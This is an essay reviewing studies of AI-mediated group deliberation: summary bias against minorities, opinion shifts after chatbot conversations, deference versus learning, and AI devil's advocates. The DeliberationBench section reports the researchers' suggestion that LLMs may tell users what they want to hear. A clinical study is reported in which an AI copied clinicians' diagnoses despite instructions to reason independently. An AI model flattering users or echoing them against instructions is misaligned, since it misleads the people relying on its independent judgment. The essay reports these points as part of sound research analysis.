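These results are a good reason not to replace citizens with simulated ones. The Habermas Machine does not do that, because people supply all the opinions and critiques and vote on the statements. Flechtner also argues that LLMs struggle to rank policies coherently, which would cast doubt on a system that relies on predicted rankings. But Tessler and colleagues trained their model to predict people's rankings. The members then ranked the statements themselves, so poor predictions would have led to statements that members disliked.

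The main objection still stands, because members of these groups never answered one another directly. Members respond to others' views in their critiques, but the others see those critiques only after the AI has rewritten them. If Z's critique leads to a reserved post for newcomers, X and Y see the post but may never see the argument for it. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that their method may lose some benefits of meeting in person, such as building relationships.

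### Plain summaries represent minorities less well

Most organizations that use AI to write for a group will paste in hundreds of comments and ask for a summary, rather than build a system that predicts votes. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a dataset they call DeliberationBank to test how well this works.

The researchers first collected 3,000 opinions from people in the United States, 300 on each of ten questions about topics such as tipping, health care and refugees. Five LLMs wrote 750 summaries of these opinions. Another 4,500 people each gave their opinion on a question and then rated a summary from 1 to 5 on criteria such as how well it reflected their perspective. The researchers used these ratings to train a small model that predicts how a person with a given opinion would rate a given summary. They used this model to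 score summaries by 18 LLMs.

To study minorities, the researchers asked roughly 1,000 new people for their opinions on each of two questions. Participants counted as the minority if they said they thought their opinion differed from that of most people in the country. Every LLM's summaries represented the minority less well than everyone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was as large as 0.08 for a question about the effects of US tariffs and about 0.02 for one about how AI had changed people's lives.

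These numbers are larger than they look. The model's 0-to-1 range covers eight points on the underlying scale because it also had to cover comparisons between summaries, so a gap of 0.08 is about 0.6 points on the 1-to-5 scale people used. The 0.08 gap is also about as large as the difference in overall score between the best and worst of the 18 LLMs, so choosing a better model might not make up for it.

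Zhu and colleagues also looked for minorities in the original ten topics by using a program to pick out unusual opinions. Those opinions scored about 0.036 lower than the rest on average, while randomly chosen opinions scored only 0.001 lower. The gap was similar for every LLM, from 0.031 to 0.040.

The exact size may be off for two reasons. First, the scores came from a model whose predictions correlated with people's actual ratings at only 0.48. That was much higher than for any general-purpose LLM, but it leaves room for error, and the model may score an opinion lower just because it is worded unusually. Second, people can be wrong about whether they are in the minority.

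Whether the gap is unfair depends on what a summary should do. The Habermas Machine study asked whether the minority's weight matched its numbers. DeliberationBank asks whether someone in the minority would feel as well represented as someone in the majority. A text can pass the first test and fail the second, as the earlier example shows, with the majority at 0.5 and the minority at −0.5:

| Minority's weight in the text | Where the text lands | Distance from the majority | Distance from the minority |
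|---|---|---|---|
| 0.29 (proportional) | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 0.36 (after critiques) | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 0.50 (equal) | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A proportional text is more than twice as far from the minority as from the majority. Some of the gap that Zhu and colleagues found could therefore reflect proportional weighting rather than neglect. Proportional weight seems fair in a statement of what a group wants, but it is a poor standard for a briefing to officials on which concerns exist, because a problem that affects 5% of residents may need more than 5% of the text to explain.

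### Some speakers disappear because of when they speak

A summary can also lose a view for reasons unrelated to how many people hold it. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, had five LLMs summarize 50 European Parliament debates containing 1,242 speeches. To check whether each speaker was represented, they asked another model what each had said according to the summary, then compared its answer with the original speech. The two did not match if the summary omitted a speaker or attributed their argument to someone else. Three human experts checked a sample of the extracted answers and judged them accurate 96% of the time.

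When a model summarized a whole debate at once, speaking order usually affected how well it represented each speaker. Two Claude models represented early speakers best. Two small models, Gemma3 and Phi-4, favored those at the end and often left out people in the middle entirely. GPT-5 showed little of this bias. Summaries were also less faithful to people who spoke languages with less text online, even when the model worked from official English translations. Several models covered parties left of center more fully than others, mainly because they omitted more of what the other parties said, not because they misreported it.

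Telling the models to give equal attention to all speakers did not reduce the order bias. Cunningham and colleagues did reduce it by having the model summarize each speech separately, under headings such as the speaker's position, arguments and proposals, and only then combine the results. This worked especially well when the model first combined all the positions, then all the arguments and so on, before writing the final summary. But the gaps between languages and parties remained. For Phi-4, the gap between parties became visible only with this method, because the simpler method had left out too many speakers from every party.

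In the DeliberationBank abstract, Zhu and colleagues warn that LLMs favor some places in the input over others, but they found no consistent pattern of order effects when they tested two models with 500 and 1,000 comments. Their results may differ from those for parliamentary summaries because a parliamentary summary has to report what each named speaker said, while a summary of public comments only has to mention each view.

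If that explanation is right, order bias is mainly a problem for people whose views no one else shares. Suppose a model overlooks a random half of the comments in the middle of a long list. A view expressed in only one of those comments has a 50% chance of being lost, while a view expressed in ten will almost certainly survive, much as a fact that everyone knows is likely to come up in a discussion. Rare views are therefore the most likely to disappear, even if the model has no preference between opinions.

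Organizers can easily reduce this risk by having the model summarize comments one by one, or by running it several times with the comments in a different order each time and comparing the results. They can't fix a gap between languages or parties this way, because reordering the comments doesn't change who wrote them.

### Would predicted approval and critiques protect minorities better?

In principle, a system like the Habermas Machine has two safeguards that a plain summary lacks. It predicts how each member will rank a draft, so a draft that ignores a member's view should get a low predicted ranking from that member. It also shows members the result and collects their criticisms.

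Predicted approval probably protects minorities less than it seems to. Under majority rule, Z's low ranking changes the outcome only if the other members are divided. This may happen fairly often, because with 16 drafts, the majority could easily be split between several it likes about equally. But the protection is weakest when the majority is large and united, which is when a minority needs it most.

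Critiques look more promising because Z knows what is missing from a draft, while a model has to predict it. The measurements fit this view. The minority's weight was proportional to its size after drafting and predicted voting, and exceeded that proportion only after the critiques.

Researchers have tested parts of this argument. The experiment in which one version of the system ignored the critiques shows that critiques made the statements more popular with the group as a whole. Tessler and colleagues also tested versions with parts removed to see what made members endorse the statements. But a statement can become more popular by pleasing the majority, so popularity is a poor measure of how dissenters fare. The minority's weight rose from 0.29 to 0.36 between the first and second drafts, but some of that rise could have come from redrafting rather than from the content of the critiques.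 None of these experiments compared how well the full system and a plain summary represent minorities.

This comparison would not be hard to run. Researchers could collect opinions from divided groups and randomly assign each group a plain summary, a statement chosen for its predicted approval, or a statement that members have also critiqued. They could then ask dissenting members how well the text represents their views, and ask outside readers to explain what the minority thinks and why. The readers' answers would help researchers identify vague statements that offend nobody, which existing measures can miss.

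It is also unclear whether critiques would work as well in large groups. Tessler and colleagues suggest that their method could in theory serve hundreds of people, but they tested it in groups of at most five, where the system has only a few critiques to consider. With 1,000 participants, somebody has to condense the critiques before anyone can act on them, and a rare objection could get lost just as a rare opinion does.

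Zaghouani proposes rules that address this more directly. Every draft would have to include at least one minority objection and a line naming the group's unresolved conflicts. Participants could challenge any clause that misrepresents them, and those with underrepresented views could make more challenges than others. To check whether a contribution influenced a clause, the system would rewrite the clause without it and see what changed. The design has yet to be tested, but it would at least stop a mediator from making a statement more agreeable by leaving out the disagreement.

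## When AI moves people's views together, have they learned or deferred?

In the Habermas Machine experiments, people's positions moved on average toward the majority's, but the measurements couldn't show whether dissenters found the arguments persuasive or just went along. The same doubt arises whenever AI brings a group's views together, because people can converge by hearing the same good argument or by trusting the same source.

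Suppose three panelists rate a candidate 50, 65 and 80, and all three say 80 after consulting an LLM. Perhaps the LLM's response traced the candidate's poor test result to a scoring error, which the panelists confirmed by checking the test. Or perhaps the response described the candidate as outstanding, and they accepted that without checking. The panelists learned something in the first case but deferred in the second, meaning they adopted a judgment because of its source rather than the reasons given for it. Either way, the average rises by 15 points and the spread falls to zero, so no measure based on the ratings alone can distinguish the two cases.

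Learning and deferring are hard to separate in practice. A panelist who hears about the scoring error but doesn't check it trusts the LLM about a fact, then works out its implications independently. Most of what we learn from other people involves some trust of this kind. The difference still matters to a group, because a panelist who knows about the error can tell a colleague, who can look into it, while one who deferred can only report that the LLM recommended the candidate.

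### AI moves average opinion in a similar direction to deliberation

One way to judge an AI's influence is to compare it with an influence that many people already consider legitimate. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses Deliberative Polls, developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, for this comparison. In these polls, a random sample of citizens answers a survey, reads balanced briefing materials, discusses the issue in small groups, questions competing experts, and answers the survey again.

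The researchers took 65 proposals from four US polls held between 2019 and 2023, which had 2,460 participants in total. Twenty-nine of the proposals concerned US policy, such as a wealth tax or ranked-choice voting, and 36 concerned how AI chatbots should behave. The researchers recruited 4,088 other Americans, who rated the proposals on one topic from 0 to 10 before and after chatting with one of six LLMs, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three quarters discussed their assigned topic with the LLM, and the rest chatted about travel. Conversations on the assigned topics lasted about ten minutes on average.

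For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change after the AI conversations with the average change in the original poll:

| | US policy | AI chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| People who said the conversation changed their views | 44.0% | 43.8% |
| Average size of a person's change, in either direction | 0.94 points | 1.30 points |
| p-value for the association with the polls | 0.02 | 0.01 |
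| The same p-value for people who discussed travel | 0.46 | 0.26 |

Discussing an issue with an AI therefore tended to move average opinion the way deliberation had, while discussing travel did not. The p-values indicate that the association is unlikely to be due to chance, but they don't measure its strength. If they came from ordinary correlations across the proposals, each correlation would be about 0.4, and the polls' results would account for a little under a fifth of the variation in the AI's effects. This estimate is rough because the test may have allowed for similarities between proposals on the same topic. Noise in both sets of data also makes the association look weaker than it is.

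People changed their answers more on questions about chatbots than on questions about US policy, perhaps because fewer of them had settled views on chatbots. The association held for both subjects, and within groups defined by party or initial opinion. The six models had similar effects, although participants liked some much better than others. Their effects differed significantly on only one of the 12 topics, emissions targets, and with that many topics tested, the difference could easily be due to chance.

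Opinions did not become more alike after the AI conversations. Their standard deviation rose by about 0.1 points, whereas it had fallen by 0.13 in the polls. The rise was not significantly larger than in the travel group (p = 0.07), so it is too early to conclude that AI drives people apart. The gap between Democrats and Republicans barely changed, whereas it had shrunk by 0.31 points in the polls. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that LLMs may tell users what they want to hear, which people with opposing views are less likely to do. They didn't test this explanation.

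### Matching deliberation doesn't prove that people weighed reasons

An average can move for different reasons. Suppose a proposal's average rating rises from 5 to 6 in a Deliberative Poll because half the participants learn that it would cost less than they thought and raise their ratings by two points each. The average would also rise to 6 if a chatbot sounded mildly enthusiastic and everyone added a point to please it or because they trusted it. *DeliberationBench* would count the two shifts as a perfect match.

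In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, a blog post about the project, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt acknowledge that models could move people in the right direction with faulty or one-sided arguments. They recommend using the benchmark alongside tests of whether people come to believe true information. They don't want companies to train models to match the polls, and they treat a missing or negative association as a warning sign but don't consider a perfect one ideal.

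The comparison also assumes that Deliberative Polls move opinion well. Kroner Dale and colleagues ask readers to accept that the changes come mainly from information, reflection and discussion. That is plausible, since the organizers work hard to achieve balance, but somebody still chooses what goes into the briefing. Another random sample might have shifted differently. If an LLM gave people better information than the briefing did, and their views shifted differently as a result, it would score worse on the benchmark.

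The polls and the models may also not be independent. The people who write the briefings and the people who write the models' training text probably draw on many of the same experts. If those experts are wrong about wind power, the poll and the chatbot could both move people in the wrong direction, and their agreement would look like confirmation.

More detailed measures could show some changes that averages miss. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) propose measuring "opinion mixing", or whether deliberation changes who agrees with whom. They use Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of people who keep their order minus the share who swap places. Suppose four people rate a proposal 2, 4, 6 and 8. If each moves up a point, they end at 3, 5, 7 and 9, and τ is 1. If they instead end at 7, 3, 9 and 5, the average and spread are the same as in the first case, but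 half the pairs have swapped places and τ is 0.

A uniform push from a trusted source would tend to leave people's views in the same order relative to one another. A new argument might reorder them, because it could affect a homeowner and a tenant differently. But people also differ in how much they trust AI, which could reorder their views without any learning. A low τ would therefore be a reason to look more closely, but it wouldn't prove that people had thought for themselves.

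### Can people follow the same leader and remain independent?

Philosophers debated a similar problem long before LLMs, in connection with Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. The theorem concerns votes between two options, one of which is correct. If all voters have the same better-than-even chance of being right, and their votes are independent, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. When each voter is right 51% of the time, the majority is right 62% of the time in a group of 250 and 98% of the time in a group of 10,000.

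It seems obvious that voters who follow the same opinion leader can't be independent. Estlund (1994), in *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, shows that they can. In one example, the leader is right 80% of the time. Two voters each agree with the leader 60% of the time and are also right 60% of the time:

| | Both voters right | One right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|
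| Leader right | 26% | 48% | 6% |
| Leader wrong | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Total | 36% | 48% | 16% |

The totals are the same as for two voters who judge independently of the leader and each other and are each right 60% of the time. In Estlund's comparison case, voters who ignore the leader are right only 55% of the time. Deference can therefore make individuals more accurate without destroying their independence.

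But deference can't be blind. Suppose a newspaper is right 70% of the time, and a voter accepts a random 70% of its recommendations and votes against the rest. The voter will be right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Estlund's condition requires voters to be right at least as often as they agree with the newspaper, which here means 70% of the time. To reach that, the voter needs some ability to tell when the newspaper is wrong, for example by knowing its blind spots or which advertisers it tries to please.

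Whether voters meet Estlund's condition depends on how often they are right when the leader is wrong, because agreeing with a leader who is right is the same as being right. Everyone who agrees with a wrong leader is also wrong, so voters can be right as often as they agree overall only if they are right at least half the time when the leader is wrong.

Even this does not guarantee independence. If voters do better when the leader is right, then one voter being right makes it more likely that the leader was right, and so that the other voter was too. The votes are independent only if an opposite tendency cancels this effect. In the table, that tendency appears in the first row, where a voter is right 52% of the time if the other voter is right and 80% of the time if the other is wrong. It's hard to imagine why real voters would behave like that.

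Estlund recognizes that such balancing would be odd and offers another example meant to avoid it, but the example doesn't quite do so. When its leader is wrong, each voter is right 50% of the time, but only 47.5% of the time if the other voter is right. Some balancing is unavoidable whenever the leader influences the voters. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, accept that influences can cancel out in principle but call such cases "exceedingly rare", especially with many voters.

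### Shared evidence limits what a crowd can achieve

Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that independence fails even when voters never influence one another. Suppose a government asks a panel of economists whether a recession is coming and prevents them from communicating. They have all still read the same statistics and learned the same theories, influences that Dietrich and Spiekermann call common causes. If the published data make the banks look healthier than they are, most of them will be wrong together.

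They solve this by considering each problem together with everything that affects all the voters. On an easy problem, each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, so a large majority is almost certainly right. When each voter is more likely to be wrong, as on a difficult problem, a large majority almost certainly is too. As the crowd grows, its accuracy therefore approaches the share of problems that are easy, plus half the share on which voters are right exactly half the time. If 80% of problems are easy and the rest are difficult, accuracy levels off near 80%, however many people join.

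A large panel can do worse than one of its members. Suppose half of the problems are easy, with each economist right 99% of the time, and half are slightly misleading, with each economist right 49% of the time. A single economist is right 74% of the time overall. A very large panel is right on nearly all the easy problems and wrong on nearly all the misleading ones, so it is right only about 50% of the time.

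The same reasoning applies to Estlund's voters without the balancing. They are right 62.5% of the time when the leader is right and 50% of the time when the leader is wrong. A huge crowd of them would be right in nearly all of the 80% of cases where the leader is right and in half of the 20% where the leader is wrong, or about 90% overall. The crowd's accuracy would approach 100% if the voters were right slightly more than half the time when the leader is wrong, and would fall to 80%, the leader's own accuracy, if they were right slightly less than half the time in those cases.

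An AI that everybody consults is also a common cause. It can make a difficult problem easy by pointing out something people had missed, or make an easy problem difficult by making a wrong answer sound convincing. Dietrich and Spiekermann say that deliberation can help, since economists who compare evidence may all become more accurate on problems they would have gotten wrong alone.

Learning therefore doesn't guarantee independence. Dietrich and Spiekermann discuss the philosopher Jeremy Waldron's claim that copying somebody's vote threatens independence, while being persuaded by their argument does not. But an argument that persuades everyone is still a common cause, and if it has a flaw that nobody notices, they will all be wrong without having deferred to anyone. The advantage of learning is that people know the argument, so somebody may find the flaw and explain it to the others.

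### Is deferring rational?

The strongest defense of deference is that if an AI is right more often than you are, and you can't tell when it's wrong, you will be right more often if you follow it. Refusing out of pride in your own judgment would be a mistake, like ignoring a doctor who diagnoses better than you do. This argument applies to each member of a group individually.

*Are good leaders truly good?* (Cato and Inoue, 2022) models rational voters who each have private evidence and also hear the same leader. If the leader is less reliable than their own evidence, they ignore the leader, and the majority vote of a large group is almost always right. If the leader is more reliable, they all follow, and the group is right exactly as often as the leader.

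For example, if 101 independent voters are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 98% of the time. If they all hear a leader who is right 70% of the time and rationally follow, each voter's accuracy rises by 10 percentage points, but the majority's falls by about 28, to 70%. The shared-adviser model has another form of this conflict between individual and crowd accuracy. A three-person panel does better by following the leader, because its majority would otherwise be right only about 65% of the time.

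People don't have to follow a leader very often for this to happen. Cato and Inoue also consider voters who are right 55% of the time on their own but blindly follow the leader on some fraction of questions. If that fraction exceeds about 9%, each voter is right less than half the time when the leader is wrong, so the majority of a large group shares the leader's errors. For example, if the leader is right 80% of the time and voters follow on 20% of questions, a large group is right only about 80% of the time. If the leader is right only 60% of the time but voters follow on just 5% of questions, the majority still becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows.

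The most serious objection to general deference is that it removes the evidence that would justify it. When the 101 voters judge for themselves and their majority disagrees with the leader, the leader is wrong in about 95% of those cases. The group can use these disagreements to find the leader's mistakes, but the disagreements disappear once everyone follows the leader. Cato and Inoue's voters know how reliable their leader is, but users of an AI have to find out, and the answer may change when the company updates the model or the group takes up a new topic.

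This objection has limits. A group can also check an AI against later events or an outside expert, and only some members need to keep judging independently. If the AI is far more accurate than the group, following it is better even if an occasional error goes undetected. The objection is strongest where feedback is slow or absent, as in hiring, where nobody learns how the rejected candidates would have done.

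### When is lasting disagreement useful?

Disagreement can also help a group gather new evidence. The philosopher Kevin Zollman argued this in 2007 and 2010 using a mathematical model. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains the model with a medical example. A group of doctors has an old drug that works 50% of the time and a new one that works 50.1% of the time, but they don't know whether the new drug is slightly better or slightly worse. Each doctor prescribes whichever drug currently seems better, learns the results of their own prescriptions and those of some colleagues, and updates their beliefs by the rules of probability.

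If all the doctors give up on the new drug, nobody collects more data on it and the mistake becomes permanent. When every doctor hears every result, the group agrees sooner but is more likely to choose the worse drug, because one unlucky run of patients can discourage everyone at once. When doctors hear from only a few colleagues, some keep trying the new drug and can later convince the rest. When the hiring managers in Gao and Bai's experiment shared results, they similarly stopped trying other groups of candidates.

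Zollman also found that doctors with strong initial opinions can keep disagreeing long enough to gather good evidence. But if they also hear from few colleagues, they may never agree on the better drug. The model therefore supports disagreement that should end once the evidence is good enough.

Rosenstock and colleagues reran the model with a wider range of assumptions, using at least 10,000 simulations for each set. Fewer connections between researchers helped only when the problem was very hard, with few researchers, little data per round and a tiny difference between the options. Otherwise, fewer connections only slowed the researchers down.

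Later research also casts doubt on Zollman's historical example. In 1954, a large study by the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer found no bacteria in people's stomachs. Many accounts blame it for persuading doctors to abandon the correct theory that bacteria cause most stomach ulcers. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, analyzed English-language publications from the decade before Palmer's study and found that researchers had already largely abandoned the theory. They add that other historical examples of harm from too much communication may be hard to find.

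Zollman's argument is most relevant to groups that use AI when their members make similar decisions repeatedly and learn the results. A company whose departments try different interview methods can later compare the people they hired. If an LLM persuades every department to use the same method, the company can't make that comparison. A panel that fills a single post doesn't get this benefit from its members' disagreement, though it may still need them to share what they know.

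### How could researchers tell learning from deference?

Hewitt and colleagues measured opinions on proposals with no agreed right answer, immediately after one conversation. Several other tests would show more about why people changed their minds.

Researchers can ask people to restate the reasons for their new view. Participants in *DeliberationBench* already wrote explanations of whether the chatbot had changed their minds, so someone could check how many gave a specific argument. But people can repeat a reason that had nothing to do with their decision. For a stricter test, researchers could later tell some participants that a fact the AI had cited was false, and tell others that the AI had made an unrelated mistake. Both groups might trust the AI less, but only people who had relied on the fact would have an additional reason to change their minds back.

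Researchers could also use the survey behind the Deliberative Reason Index, which Flechtner recommends, to see whether people's considerations and rankings change together. If a panelist now prefers A to C and also puts less weight on test scores, they may have a reason for the switch. If only the ranking has changed, deference becomes more likely.

For a group, the most important test is whether people resist the same model when it's wrong. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time on questions with two possible answers, and two groups of users are also each right 80% of the time:

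| | Right when the AI is right | Right when the AI is wrong | Large majority's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who copy the AI | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Users who judge its reasons | 85% | 60% | almost 100% |

The last column assumes that users share no other errors. Measuring individual accuracy alone would not reveal any difference between these groups. In the experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, people often adopted an AI's wrong answers, but they had little knowledge that would help them catch its mistakes. A fairer test would use an AI that is usually right but makes some errors that people have enough information to notice, and would compare its users with people who answer the same questions without AI.

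Researchers can also check whether people still hold the view later. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025), for example, uses one-year data to investigate whether the judgments people form in deliberation influence how they vote. A view that disappears within days probably had little support. A lasting view is harder to interpret, because people may remember a conclusion long after they forget that it came from a chatbot. Researchers would learn more by asking people for their reasons again after a few months, or by seeing how they respond to a good counterargument.

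Finally, on questions with known answers, researchers can measure whether people move toward the truth. Spiro's analysis of Metaculus tried to separate this from movement toward the models' forecasts. The test shows whether the influence was beneficial, but someone who blindly copies an accurate AI will pass it, and someone who thinks carefully about a misleading argument may fail. It also can't be used directly on questions without a known answer, such as how a council should divide money between parks and libraries. Researchers could still ask the members about relevant facts, such as what a new library would cost to run, and see whether the people who changed their minds were the ones who had learned the answer.

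## Which arrangements keep judgments independent?

On most questions, nobody can tell afterwards whether a group's members learned from an AI or deferred to it, but a group can choose to use AI in ways that make deference less damaging. Facilitators that can't see the answer, suggested messages that take account of partners' views, and members' critiques of drafts are all meant to protect what people contribute during a discussion. A group can also protect the judgments themselves by collecting them before anyone sees the AI's answer, having an AI challenge the emerging view, consulting several models, or combining human and model judgments by formula.

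### Recording judgments first keeps what members knew

Suppose our three panelists would rate a candidate 50, 60 and 70, and an LLM's rating is 80. If each panelist moves halfway toward the LLM, they end at 65, 70 and 75. Their average is now 70, halfway between their original average of 60 and the LLM's 80, so the LLM has as much weight as all three of them together. Someone who sees only the final ratings can't recover the original ones, because a 70 could come from a panelist who started at 60 and moved halfway, or from one who started at 70 and ignored the LLM. If the panelists write down their ratings before seeing the LLM's, the panel still has all four opinions and can decide how much the LLM's should count.

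In the shared-adviser model, recording members' judgments before they see the AI's estimate helps large groups most. With 100 members and an AI whose typical error is 5, each member does best by giving the AI a weight of 0.81, but when all of them do so, the crowd's squared error rises from 5 to 16.4. If an organizer instead combines the average of the first judgments with the AI's estimate, the squared error falls to 4.2. The best weight on the AI is then C/(C + t²), or one sixth, where C is the squared error of the first judgments' average and t is the AI's typical error. This counts the AI once but gives it more weight than one vote in 101, which would waste most of its accuracy and leave the error at 4.9. For a panel of three, recording first judgments cuts the error only from 17.7 to 15.0.

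A weight of about one half on an AI's advice seems realistic. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that pathology experts moved an average of 51% of the way from their own assessment toward an AI's. They moved toward the AI whether its advice would improve their assessment or make it worse.

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested how the timing of AI advice affects people's judgments. In the first of two experiments, 150 people in Spain judged defendants in three criminal cases, based on seven witness testimonies per case. A supposed AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low. Its ratings fit the testimonies in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. Half of the participants saw the AI's rating before judging, and the other half judged first. Wrong ratings made people's judgments less accurate, particularly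 when they saw the rating first.

This result is unsurprising, because people who judge first can't have copied a mistake they haven't seen. It doesn't show that they would resist the AI's mistake after seeing it. Agudo and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that tested this by asking people to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish. People who answered before seeing a wrong AI suggestion followed it less often than those who saw it first, but some still followed it.

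In many workplaces, people instead see the AI's assessment before making their own. Officials in Catalonia see an assessment by RisCanvi, a system that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, and then confirm or change it. They disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although just 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. Many of the assessments they confirm may be correct ratings of low-risk prisoners. But the officials never record their own judgments first, so we can't tell from their decisions how often they had doubts.

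The main drawback is that people who have committed to an answer make less use of good advice. In an experiment on reading medical images, *Who Goes First?* (2022) found that participants who recorded a provisional answer agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. Recording an answer first didn't make them take longer, however. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) describes a similar pattern in earlier research, where experts who judged first made less use of an AI that was more accurate than they were.

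This stubbornness is a serious problem if the group relies on its members to pass on what the AI got right. It matters much less if the group counts the AI's judgment separately, because good advice then affects the result even if every member ignores it.

The order may also matter less when people and AI exchange reasons. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomized trial led by Selin Everett, 70 clinicians diagnosed cases with a custom AI system. The clinician and the AI each assessed the case, and the system then listed where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 9.9 percentage points higher than with conventional resources when the AI's opinion came first, and 6.8 points higher when it came second. The difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance (p = 0.22).

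The clinicians' diagnoses also influenced the AI's. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*, the AI often repeated the clinician's diagnoses when it came second, despite instructions to reason independently. In a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it came second and 3% when it came first. A hiring panel should therefore give an LLM the applications but not the panelists' ratings.

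The panelists should also be able to write "I don't know". In experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, that answer nearly disappeared when people had AI advice. The panelists would have to write their answers early, because search engines and office software increasingly show AI answers before anyone asks for them.

### An AI devil's advocate adds arguments, not an independent judgment

A devil's advocate takes its position whether or not that position is right, so the position isn't evidence about the answer and the group shouldn't count it as a vote. The advocate can help only by getting members to examine their reasons or mention something they had kept to themselves.

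Chiang, Lu and colleagues tested this with 350 people in 120 groups, most with three members (*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, 2024). The groups predicted whether each of eight criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each member made a private prediction, saw a prediction from an AI model called RiskComp, discussed the case by text chat, and predicted again. The majority's final prediction became the group's decision.

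The researchers had deliberately trained RiskComp without any Black defendants who had few prior crimes. In the experiment, it was right about only 37.5% of such defendants, compared with 62.5% of other defendants. Some groups had no devil's advocate. In the rest, GPT-3.5 played that role, arguing against either RiskComp's prediction or the group's initial majority view. It either posted three short criticisms at the start or replied throughout the discussion whenever a member argued for the view it opposed.

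Only the version of the devil's advocate that argued with RiskComp's supporters throughout the discussion made groups significantly more accurate than groups without a devil's advocate. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, which is about 6 or 7 percentage points if groups are correct about 60% of the time. The evidence is thin because the 95% confidence interval starts just above zero (p = 0.047) and this was one of four versions compared with no devil's advocate.

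The gain also came mainly from the kinds of defendants RiskComp was trained on. None of the versions significantly reduced how often groups followed RiskComp when it was wrong, which is the change a group worried about shared errors would most want. Chiang and colleagues suggest that the devil's advocate might have done better with information about RiskComp's training data. That seems right, since a lack of similar cases in the training data is a better reason to doubt a model's prediction than a general challenge.

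Arguing against the majority had no significant effect on accuracy. Groups with the successful version of the devil's advocate had the longest discussions and the highest accuracy, but their members gave their own performance the lowest ratings. They also rated the usefulness of their teammates' information at 3.8 out of 5, compared with 4.4 in groups without a devil's advocate.

People who really disagree with a majority may need something different from simulated dissent. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied 96 people in South Korea, in groups of three "seniors" and one "junior" that chose a new team leader or a contractor. The researchers encouraged seniors to prefer a safe option and juniors a bold one, and told juniors that their pay depended on the seniors' evaluation.

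Every group made one decision without AI and one with it. In half of the groups, GPT-4o posted a counterargument after every eight messages. In the other half, the junior could also send GPT-4o private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors didn't know about this channel, so they couldn't tell that the AI's objections might have come from the junior.

| Juniors' average ratings (1 to 7) | No AI | AI counterarguments | AI also relayed the junior's views |
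|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalized | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Overall experience of the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

Juniors liked having an AI that disagreed with the seniors, but they felt worse when it spoke for them. Seniors found the AI easy to dismiss, and one said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." When seniors ignored an argument the AI had presented for a junior, the junior had lost the chance to defend it in person.

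The groups chose what the seniors preferred about 80% of the time, and the counterarguments left decisions largely unchanged. Lee and colleagues had only a dozen juniors in each AI condition and told them which opinions to hold, so these results are tentative. They still suggest that simulated dissent can make a minority more comfortable without giving it more influence.

An AI might help more by drawing on what a dissenter knows. Córdova and colleagues told their private facilitator to base its challenges on the attributes each member could see, which at least directs members to facts the others may lack.

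### More AI advisers don't always help

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested how people use advice from several AI models, which looks like an easy way to get independent opinions. In the main study, 260 people in Japan each made 50 predictions about one of three things: whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. They answered first, then saw advice from one, three or five AIs, and answered again.

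People were right about 64% of the time on their own. On the income task, final accuracy was 70.6% with one adviser and 73.7% with three. On the dating task, median accuracy rose from 64% to 68%. The reoffending task showed no significant difference, and five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task.

The advisers were decision trees, a simple kind of statistical model, not different LLMs, though GPT-4o wrote their explanations. Each was right on exactly 70% of the cases. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right 78% of the time with three advisers and 84% with five, so participants with five should have had the most to gain.

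Agreement among the advisers had a strong influence. The next table covers cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the majority of a three-AI panel:

| Task | What participants did | All three AIs agreed | One AI dissented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Switched when the majority was right | 90% | 46% |
| Income | Kept their answer when the majority was wrong | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | Switched when the majority was right | 54% | 31% |
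| Reoffending | Kept their answer when the majority was wrong | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | Switched when the majority was right | 59% | 37% |
| Dating | Kept their answer when the majority was wrong | 32% | 65% |

When one AI dissented, people kept more of their right answers but corrected fewer of their wrong ones. Tsuchiya and Baba recommend showing minority views, which makes sense if the aim is independence. Whether it also improves accuracy depends on how often the majority is right. The researchers didn't control when the AIs agreed, so the cases where they agreed may also have differed in difficulty from those where they didn't.

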